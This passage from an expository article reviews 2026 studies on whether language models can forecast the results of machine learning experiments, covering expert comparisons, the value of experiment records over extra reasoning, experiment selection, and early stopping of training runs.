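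To compare the system with people, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction, and each group's majority view counted as its answer. Of 45 pairs, the experts got 22 right (48.9%) and the system 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would together have got 27 right (60%). This is good evidence that experts find such predictions hard, but 45 pairs are too few to show how much better the system is. The system's 63.6% on unpublished ideas is weaker evidence, because it got 21 right out of only 33 pairs after ties were excluded. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

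*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which models compared complete programs for 26 machine learning tasks. The better of the two main models chose correctly in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. The model was right 56.7% of the time with the code alone, 61.3% with a written analysis of the data, and 56.8% with an analysis of unrelated data. The improvement therefore came from relevant facts about the data, not from the extra text. A short description of the data helps, but predictions based on it are still far too inaccurate to replace the experiment.

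### Records and reasoning

Results from earlier experiments seem to help present models predict new results more than additional thought does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 real experiments, which had taken 171,862 GPU-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of new changes, with and without these records, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 means the order matches perfectly and 0 means there is no relationship. Across five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, records from the other four settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

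In one setting, with a language model of 100 million weights, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Of 13 models, the weakest with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

This is evidence that a researcher can't replace experiments with thought, but thinking does help in some cases. Bansal and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could explain 35% of the variance at its lowest reasoning level and 49% at its highest. Records can also mislead. Wang and colleagues tested a simple method that predicted the effect of a change by looking up similar ones. It predicted that a variant of an optimiser called Muon would improve Nanochat, a small language model project, because such variants had mostly helped in other settings. But Nanochat already used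 Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse without any records.

Supplying a model with experiment records takes a lot of computing unless the records already exist. Wang and colleagues simulated research projects in which a model chose 24 experiments to run. Giving the model 244 records from the same setting at the start raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%. An experiment in that setting takes about 18 GPU-hours on average, so producing those records would take about 4,400 GPU-hours, ten times as much as the 24 experiments. Records from other settings raised the best improvement by 11.6%, so a laboratory with a large archive could benefit without running new experiments to collect records.

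These predictors don't need a model of the data distribution because the results they learn from already reflect its effects. Most of those results come from experiments on natural data. If researchers relied on forecasts instead of running experiments, those results would gradually become less relevant to new methods and new kinds of data.

### Choosing experiments and stopping them early

Forecasts can save compute without fully replacing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments, using a separate AI agent to write and run the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. The best human attempts used about 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

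They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and results of earlier ones in the same project. They compared the models' error with the error from simply guessing that the score would stay the same. To find how much error was unavoidable because of random variation in training and scoring, they repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each. The latest models had closed about half the gap between the simple guess's error and the unavoidable error. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

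A researcher can also start a run on natural data and stop it early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose which run to finish in groups of related pretraining runs. The chosen runs ended close to the best final loss. This took less training than a rule of keeping the current leaders would need, by 33.5% in one comparison and 42.6% in another. Showing the models related past runs cut their error in predicting loss curves by 39%.

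The beginning of a run already gives some evidence of how the algorithm responds to the data, and no stand-in has to imitate that response. But it doesn't show everything that will happen later. None of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably identify runs that would eventually fail.
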